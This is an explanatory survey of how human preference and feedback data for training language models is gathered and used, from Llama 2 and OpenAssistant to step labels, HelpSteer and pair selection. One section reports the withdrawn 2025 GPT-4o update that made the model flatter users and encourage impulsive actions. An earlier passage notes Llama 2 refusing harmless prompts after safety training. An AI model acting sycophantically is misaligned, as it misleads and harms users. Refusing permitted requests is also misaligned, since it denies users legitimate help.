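*Llama 2* (2023) describes the largest of these collections. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better/unsure. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

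Meta had first collected 27,540 demonstrations. When it checked 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the labellers', so the company moved its labelling effort to comparisons.

Like Anthropic, Meta separated helpfulness from safety and gave labellers different guidelines for each. For safety, labellers wrote prompts likely to draw out an unsafe reply, then picked the safest reply rather than the most harmful. Under the guidelines, a good reply to a risky request should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, then add useful information if possible. Anthropic's harm task had lacked this positive guidance. Helpfulness and safety still conflicted, however. As Meta added safety data, the model became more cautious about harmless prompts containing sensitive words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

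Labellers in the safety task also recorded whether each reply was safe. Meta excluded pairs in which the labeller preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. Both replies were safe in 47% of the remaining pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Training the safety reward model on the safety labels as well as the comparisons raised the share of unsafe replies it detected from 73.0% to 90.4%.

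Meta used the degree of preference as a margin, m, which it subtracted from the difference between the two rewards:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

Take the bicycle answers from the start, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. Without a margin, the difference of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.37. If the labeller called the first answer "significantly better" and m is 1, the adjusted difference is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80, even though the reward model already had the answers in the right order. Training then pushes the two rewards further apart. Meta tried two sets of margins, which give these losses for the same pair:

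| Labeller's verdict | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.31 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

Adding a margin improved accuracy only slightly. On helpfulness comparisons, the reward model correctly predicted 62.5% of choices without a margin, 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. On pairs with a "significantly better" answer, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one. The large margin slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can make reinforcement learning harder to control.

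Besides their use in the loss, the verdicts show how useful a comparison is. The reward model correctly predicted labellers' choices far more often when they rated a reply "significantly better" than when they rated it "negligibly better", where it was right only about 55% of the time. The share of these near-ties rose sharply over the 14 batches as the model improved. Meta had labellers start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones, but much of the later data still came from choices that labellers considered close.

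### Volunteers and message trees

Companies kept most of this data private. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, set out to build a public alternative in which people wrote both sides of the conversation. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers helped produce 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and that people wrote all but 8,576 of the messages.

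The project stored conversations as trees. The root is an opening prompt. Several volunteers write replies to it, and others write follow-ups to those replies. Any path from the root is a possible conversation. A live chat continues only from the chosen reply, but a tree can continue from several replies to the same message.

Volunteers did one small task at a time:

- write an opening prompt
- reply as the assistant
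- reply as the user, perhaps with a follow-up question or a change of direction
- label a message for spam, breaches of the guidelines and qualities such as helpfulness or humour
- rank several replies to the same message

Because the work was divided into separate tasks, a volunteer who left after one had still contributed something usable. The person who wrote a follow-up need not have asked the original question, so the conversations imitate a user's changing needs rather than record them. Paths through the tree supplied demonstrations, and rankings of the replies supplied comparisons. Several people ranked each set of replies, and the software combined their rankings with a voting method. Because people wrote the replies, the comparisons showed which human answers volunteers preferred but revealed little about the typical faults of a model.

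The project rewarded volunteers with points and places on a leaderboard. They earned some points only later, if others ranked their replies highly, and lost points for spam. A "Trollboard" listed the volunteers with the most complaints against them so that moderators could check their work first. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. At publication, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees consisted of a single prompt, and 10,968 were complete, with about eight messages each.

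Open recruitment produced an uneven sample of the public. A small number of people wrote a large share of the messages, English and Spanish dominated, and most of the 270 people who answered a survey were men.

### Votes from users

A chatbot's users write prompts for their own purposes and know whether an answer helped, so they can judge answers to requests that would puzzle a hired labeller. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in May 2023, is built around such choices and, like Search Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). They can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and the site names the models only after the vote.

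*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert judgments. By April 2025 the total had passed 3 million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chatbot Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models. *DSArena* (2026) lists similar sites for computer code and scientific questions, and extends the method to full data analyses.

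Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, with buttons for thumbs up and thumbs down. Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor DPO can use these clicks directly, because both need two answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that only needs each answer to be labelled desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a starting point.

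KTO, like DPO, gives an answer an implied reward based on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model:

implied reward = ln(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

DPO compares this with the implied reward of the rejected answer. KTO compares it with a baseline, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted on average. With equal weight on both kinds of verdict, the losses are

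desirable answer: 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−β(implied reward − baseline))

undesirable answer: 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−β(baseline − implied reward))

Suppose the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write an answer, so the implied reward is 0.69. If the baseline is 0.2 and β is 1, the loss is 0.38 for a thumbs up and 0.62 for a thumbs down. Training makes the answer more likely after a thumbs up and less likely after a thumbs down. Developers can weight the two ratings differently when one is much more common.

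Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing comparisons into single verdicts, labeling each chosen answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, although its training data no longer showed which answers had been paired. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. These are strong results for the training method, but the data came from existing preference collections, including Anthropic's and OpenAssistant's, rather than from thumb clicks in a chatbot. People who click are a self-selected group and may do so for many reasons.

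### Checking whether users pay attention

Nobody pays users to vote carefully, and a company cannot slip test questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A user who reads both should choose the stronger model more often, while a user who clicks at random will choose each half the time. They describe this with the formula

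P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a half-attentive one 62%. Over 50 votes, that is 37 choices against 31, a gap small enough for chance to hide in many cases. The method therefore estimates how attentiveness varies across all users before judging each individual.

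Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the DPO-trained model's win rate over its starting model by one to six percentage points, depending on the prompts and the mixture of users. When both answers came from the same model, the filter could not tell which users were attentive, and the win rate stayed at 59%. Removing users according to their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

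Real users may differ in taste as well as attention. The main tests assumed that every attentive user would favour the stronger model equally often. Someone who reads carefully but likes the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, so the filter would remove their votes. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to allow for such differences.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Careful votes can still reward the wrong quality. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

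OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this feedback often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

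The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The results were favourable, as one would expect if the model had learned to please people in the short term. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the users had responded well. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

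## Marking steps and passages, scoring qualities and correcting answers, from 2023

A comparison or a thumbs up applies to a whole answer. When a labeller rejects a 40-line solution because of an error in line 31, the record does not show where the error was or that the first 30 lines were correct. A reward model can learn to locate such errors only from patterns across many verdicts. WebGPT's labellers marked the support for each claim, but the final reward model learned only from their overall verdicts. Later projects trained models on more detailed feedback, in which labellers marked steps or passages, scored separate qualities, or corrected and commented on answers.

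### Marking each step of a solution

In mathematics, one wrong step can ruin a long solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had labellers check solutions from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write one step per line. The labeller saw the problem, its correct final answer and the model's solution, and gave each step one of three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards the solution.
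- **Neutral:** the step meets the same standard but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Under these definitions, even a correct step could be negative if its calculations were too hard to check.

One problem asks for the average test score in a class of 30, where 20 students scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. A labeller following the instructions might have marked GPT-4's solution, shortened here, like this:

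| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| Add up the scores and divide by the number of students | Positive |
| The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 | Positive |
| The distributive property can simplify this | Neutral |
| The total equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100 | Negative |
| The total is 1,680 + 720 + 100, or 2,500 | None |
| 2,500 ÷ 30 is 83.33 | None |

The correct average is 84. The fourth step changed one of the two scores of 100 to 80, which made the total wrong, though the arithmetic after that is correct. Checking the final answer would show only that 83.33 is wrong.

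The task ended at the first negative step, so labellers did not have to decide how to treat correct arithmetic based on an error. This also limited the extra work of marking steps, because when a final answer is hard to check, the only way to judge a solution is to look for its first mistake.

An earlier version of the task offered labellers several possible next steps at each point and let them write their own if they rated all of them negative. Labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, some of which continued with reasonable remarks but no progress. This version supplied only about 5% of the data.

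The finished dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or nearly 11 labels per solution. Before the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items. The researchers mixed more test items into the work and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far.

To avoid using labellers' time on obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly chose convincing wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. Each contained at least one error that the reward model had missed. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct. In a simulation where a model did the labelling, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

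The reward model learned to predict the label of each step. Its score for a solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. If the first four steps above had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.05, they would score 0.05, while four steps at 0.97 would score 0.89. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82 and twenty score 0.67. The share of test problems solved stayed between 77% and 79% whether the researchers counted the neutral label as positive or negative.

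The best result was 78.2% on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with the reward model choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from newer maths and science exams, with 100 solutions to each, it chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

These figures do not isolate the value of step labels. The reward model trained on whole-solution labels had a training set about ten times as large, its solutions were chosen at random, and an automatic check had passed some that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Human labels for a matched comparison would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model to label solutions for training much smaller reward models. Step labels beat whole-solution labels on identical solutions at every dataset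 size. This held even when the large model also judged the whole solutions, which removed most of the problem of passing right answers with bad reasoning.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found no such advantage in final answers on primary-school problems. Labellers marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Training on these labels led to about the same rate of wrong answers as training on final answers, but it reduced faulty reasoning behind right answers. Lightman and colleagues think the two results are compatible, because in their data a few step labels helped about as much as many final-answer checks, and the advantage of step labels grew with more labels.

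Step labels also did not make the reward model reliable at catching plausible errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. GPT-4 counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour. This count was wrong because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, but the reward model accepted the step.

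### Who labels steps in 2026

Models now produce most new step labels. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) notes that the high cost of manual labelling limits how much can be done. A widely used substitute, Math-Shepherd, cuts off a solution after a step, has a model complete it several times and records how often the final answer is right. If six of eight continuations from the third step above reached 84 and none from the fourth did, the steps would score 0.75 and 0. This method needs a known final answer, and a model that recovers from an error can make a bad step look good. *SPRM* (2026) derives step labels from final outcomes without human labellers, continuations or a model as judge.

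People still check automatic labels and build tests. For *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains a reward model for data analysis, experts compared model-generated labels with their own before the researchers scaled up the labelling. Human labellers spent about 10 minutes on each entry of *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test for reward models that score steps.

Automatic labels are weakest where there is no fact to check. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of systems that search for information and then answer. The researchers labelled 50 trajectories (full sequences of searches, reasoning and answers) and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. When a leading AI model checked the labels separately, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning, which was judged on whether it added anything useful.

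### Marking passages in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, applied the idea to prose. Their 15 labellers read a question, several Wikipedia passages, a human-written answer for guidance and one answer from a small language model. They highlighted each error in the model's answer and chose its type, then marked any sentences in the passages that the answer should have used. Finally, they corrected the model's answer with as few changes as possible.

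For training, the researchers grouped the marked errors into three types: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable claims; and missing information. Each highlighted passage could have only one type, and irrelevance took priority, so an irrelevant false claim counted only as irrelevant. This rule partly explains why 76% of the highlighted errors were of the first type.

Two labellers rarely highlighted exactly the same words. They agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant or had another problem from the first group, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether information was missing. Because 75% of answers had something missing, some of the agreement on missing information would occur by chance. If each labeller marked 75% of answers as missing information, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance,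 which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.6.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each group and applied each reward to the part of the text it scored. Their example is an answer to the question of whether water boils faster at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and the second correctly gives the lower boiling point as the reason. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, the second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. For ordinary RLHF, the example shows a single reward of −0.35, which would not distinguish the false sentence from the true one.

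Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to one question in six pairs. Marking therefore gave more detail at no extra cost per question, but labellers assessed one answer instead of four. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes.

The gain in overall quality was small and could be due to chance. On 200 questions, labellers preferred the model trained on detailed marks 61 times (30.5%) and the model trained on comparisons 49 times (24.5%), with the rest tied. The benefits were clearer for specific faults. The model trained on marks gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, and it made fewer factual errors. Training on comparisons also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text.

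Separate rewards also let a developer choose which faults matter most, though the three rewards conflicted. Without the relevance reward, answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens on average as the model copied from the passages. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made up more information. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new kind of task needs its own list of faults and its own reward models.

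### Scoring five qualities

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use scores that can apply to almost any answer. For the first, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 labellers score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

- **Helpfulness:** how useful the answer is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for.
- **Coherence:** whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
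- **Complexity:** whether it uses words a child could understand or the language of an expert.
- **Verbosity:** whether it is brief or full of detail.

The last two describe an answer but don't measure its quality. The researchers included verbosity because reward models trained on comparisons can learn to score longer answers higher even when they aren't better. They also argued that scoring takes less work than comparing every pair of answers, although ranking the answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did, avoids most of that extra work.

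The first use of these scores was a kind of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learned from answers tagged with their scores. A developer could then request, say, high correctness and low verbosity. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. The model trained with all five qualities scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks. Leaving out any one quality lowered the score to between 6.92 and 7.17, and leaving out correctness caused the largest drop.

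In the second dataset, the scores trained a reward model directly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used regression, which trains a model to predict a number:

loss = average of (predicted score − labellers' score)²

If labellers rated an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicted 2.4, the squared error would be 0.36. Like other ratings, the predicted scores can be compared across prompts.

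Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so the researchers combined three of the predictions:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Predictions of 2.4, 3.1 and 3.8 would give 5.75. Complexity and verbosity do not enter the formula.

For this dataset, about 1,000 labellers scored 21,362 answers, with at least three people scoring each. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that counts a four-point gap 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Agreement on helpfulness was initially only 0.465. The researchers then clarified how the instructions applied to hard cases, removed unreliable labellers and kept the three most similar sets of scores for answers that had up to five. Agreement rose to 0.706, and to 0.791 once they dropped answers on which labellers still differed by more than two points.

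They discarded about half of the scores, and that alone explains some of the improvement in agreement. Kappa for coherence reached only 0.428, but kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer deserves the same score, and nearly all of these answers were coherent.

A better test is how well the data trains a reward model. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on four public datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

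| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmful conversations | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% |

HelpSteer2 did best with only about 10,000 pairs of answers, far fewer than Anthropic's collection. But the original HelpSteer used the same five scores and came last, so the format alone cannot explain the result. HelpSteer2 also had several labellers per answer, much stricter checks and stronger models writing the answers.

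Scores other than helpfulness may add little to a reward model. In HelpSteer2, correctness scores nearly duplicated helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.94. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that training on helpfulness alone gave slightly better accuracy than training on all five scores, 93.0% against 92.4%. The other scores are more useful to a developer who wants to control length or difficulty. Scoring the same qualities for every request also misses what matters in a particular one, a problem that rubrics later addressed with criteria written for each prompt.

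### Editing the better answer

A corrected answer shows what to change, which a low score for correctness does not. Meta made correction part of the comparison task for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), labellers first chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was. They could then improve the chosen answer by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. This produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

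Ranking three answers gives three comparisons instead of one. The edited answer also sets a higher standard than either original, which helps when both are poor. If the labeller changes only one wrong sentence in the advice about a bicycle chain, the edited and chosen answers differ only in that sentence, so comparing them locates the fault much more precisely than comparing two unrelated answers. But the labeller must be able to write the improvement, or at least explain it. Meta did not publish a test that separated the effect of the edits from the rest of its training.

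### Written critiques and planted bugs

Labellers can also describe a fault in words, and their comments can train a model to find faults for other labellers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model on critiques that labellers had written of short summaries answering questions about a text. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. The experiment did not test whether their judgments then trained a better model.

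Comparing critiques is difficult because the labeller has to know whether each alleged fault is real. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, avoided this problem for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). A labeller inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had just discovered it. The same labeller then compared several critiques of the altered code and could easily see which ones had caught the bug. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4.

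Planted bugs might differ from the mistakes that models make, so the researchers also tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs. Labellers preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Training a reward model on labellers' written justifications does not always make it more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write these justifications before choosing an answer was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one trained only to choose the better answer.

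### Separating comments from edits

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had different people comment on answers and edit them. Three to five labellers wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer, beginning with a fixed sentence that rated it from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. A second group edited the answer to follow the comments from the three labellers who agreed most. The researchers left out answers that most labellers had called perfectly helpful, which needed no editing, or not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. More than 7,000 labellers commented on 81,642 answers and edited 14,461.

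Many early editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing, while edits that followed the comments added 32. The researchers collected new edits and kept the poor early ones as rejected examples for training.

The researchers trained one model on the comments to criticise answers, and another on the edits to revise them. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the revising model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments identified clear faults. Most of the words in an edited answer come from the original, so a model that copies the original predicts most tokens correctly and gets a low loss. The researchers fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to score good edits above both poor edits and unchanged answers.

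The two models together raised one Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts whose answers a language model judges, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model improved only from 85.0 to 87.0, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With more drafts and comments per prompt, the stronger model reached 91.0, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16, which generated a similar amount of text.

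The comments themselves helped only on harder prompts. The researchers trained another revising model on the same edits but without the comments. On Arena Hard it scored 84.5, compared with 86.4 for the model trained with comments and 85.0 for the unrevised answers, although these gaps are close to the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which has much simpler prompts, the model trained without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

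Most of these scores came from language models acting as judges. In a small test, human labellers compared the full system's revised answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Of the 44 prompts with valid judgments, they considered the revised answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

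## Tests of whether the task format changes the labels, 2023 to 2026

Most of the projects described so far used one task format each, so differences between their labels could come from the labellers, the prompts or the models as easily as from the format. Since 2023, several research groups have varied the format or checked people's judgments against known right answers.

### Ratings against comparisons

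Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people's ratings of answers agree with their comparisons of the same answers. If one answer gets a 6 and another a 4, for example, a labeller who compares the two should prefer the first. The study used 26 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a tie. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them.

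The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences and set them against the comparisons:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats matched on 40.6% of pairs. On 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and on 14% they produced opposite winners. About 33% of pairs would match by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

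Bansal and colleagues conclude that people judge differently when rating than when comparing, but different people did the two tasks, and people doing the same task also disagreed. In the researchers' check, a fourth person's choices matched the combined choices of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so much of the conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people. The pairs on which the two formats disagreed also tended to be closer in quality.

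Some labellers' explanations suggest that the format affected their judgments. For one pair of answers, labellers who compared the two preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Labellers who rated the denser answer by itself marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The format also affected which model scored higher. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons, all produced by GPT-3.5 because human labels cost too much. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from the same policy. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, the policy won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models improved the win rate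 by similar amounts, 5.0 and 4.3 points. A model may score higher when the test uses the same format as its training data.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the same labellers rate two answers side by side and then choose between them. Labellers could pick one of three degrees of preference in each direction or reject both answers as invalid, but they could not call a tie. The ratings and choices agreed far better than in the earlier study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Some of this agreement comes from the design, since labellers chose just after giving their scores. The choices still added detail, because labellers showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score.

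With both kinds of label for the same answers, the researchers could run the first matched test of reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons. They also tried a new way to use the degree of preference, multiplying the usual loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × ln P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

For the two bicycle answers from the start, the usual loss of 0.37 is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference, which gives 0.37, 0.74 or 1.11. A strong preference therefore counts as much as three copies of a slight one. For Llama 2, Meta instead used a margin, which requires a minimum gap between the two rewards.

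| Labels used to train the reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring degree | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with degree as a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by degree | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by degree | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little if training uses everything the labellers recorded. The test has about 3,000 items, which gives a standard error of about half a point, so the scores for ratings and weighted comparisons are effectively equal. Combining them gave a small gain, but the combined model learned from both kinds of label, so the experiment does not show whether a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between the two formats. But, as with InstructGPT's rankings, choosing between two answers probably adds little work once a labeller has rated both.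 Labellers do need to make the choice themselves, because comparisons calculated from the ratings trained worse reward models in early experiments.

### Answers too alike to choose between

Labellers can only choose between the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model nearly always writes secular replies, labellers will compare one secular reply with another, and their choices won't show whether they would have preferred a reply that affirms their faith.

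In a study at Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three answers were selected by hand to differ in values, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. For most prompts, the values came from two scales used in research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to individual self-expression.

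People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the individual preferences in the survey. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

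Asking one model to write all four answers together, and to make them "represent diverse values", raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The instruction did not name any of the values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test whether more varied candidate answers help training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference collection with an unusually varied group of labellers. GPT-4o stood in for the labellers and always picked the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. It also judged whether the fine-tuned models expressed that value better than the original model. Models trained on ordinary answers won only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on deliberately varied answers from a single model won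 about 70% to 90% of the time. The researchers chose this design to isolate the effect of the candidate answers, so the results don't show how well training would work with real people's noisier choices.

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 human comparisons, then collected in the same way from 3,603 labellers in the five countries. The labellers earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. For the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one. They also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

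### Choosing pairs under a fixed budget

Answers are much cheaper to generate than to label, so a developer can generate many and pay for judgments on only the most useful pairs. Ibarz and colleagues found in 2018 that selecting video clips by uncertainty did not help. Newer methods have done better, though mostly without new human labels.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgments of 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their best method pairs items in rounds, like a chess tournament, and favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain. It scores each pair as P × (1 − P), where P is the estimated probability that the first item wins, so an even match scores 0.25 and one with a 90% favourite scores 0.09. The method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to recover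 the hidden scores more accurately than this method did.

The method would probably save less in real labelling. The simulation put all 100 items in one list, whereas labellers normally compare only answers to the same prompt. The method also needs each round's results before it can choose the next pairs, and it favours close matches, on which real labellers are least reliable.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead choose the whole batch before anyone labels it. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a policy trained by DPO falls short of the best possible one. In the simplest case, where each feature of an answer can be treated separately, both bounds are proportional to

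(1 / number of labels) × sum over features of (importance ÷ coverage)

Importance is how strongly a feature affects what the policy writes. Coverage is the average squared difference in that feature between the two answers in a labelled pair. Suppose length and politeness both have an importance of 1, and their coverages add up to 1. If the coverage is split evenly, the sum of importance divided by coverage is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. If length gets 90% of the coverage, the sum is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1, and the developer needs 2.8 times as many labels for the same result. Once labellers have judged enough pairs that differ mainly in length, paying for more of them is therefore a poor use of money.

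In simulations with 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, this selection reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with one published method and by 58% to 61% compared with another. Pairing the answers that the starting model was most likely to write did badly. Han and colleagues also selected half of 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmful conversations. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a model trained on the selected half won more often than one trained on an arbitrary half. They did not test whether people find the selected pairs slower or harder to judge.

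### Highlighting and discussion

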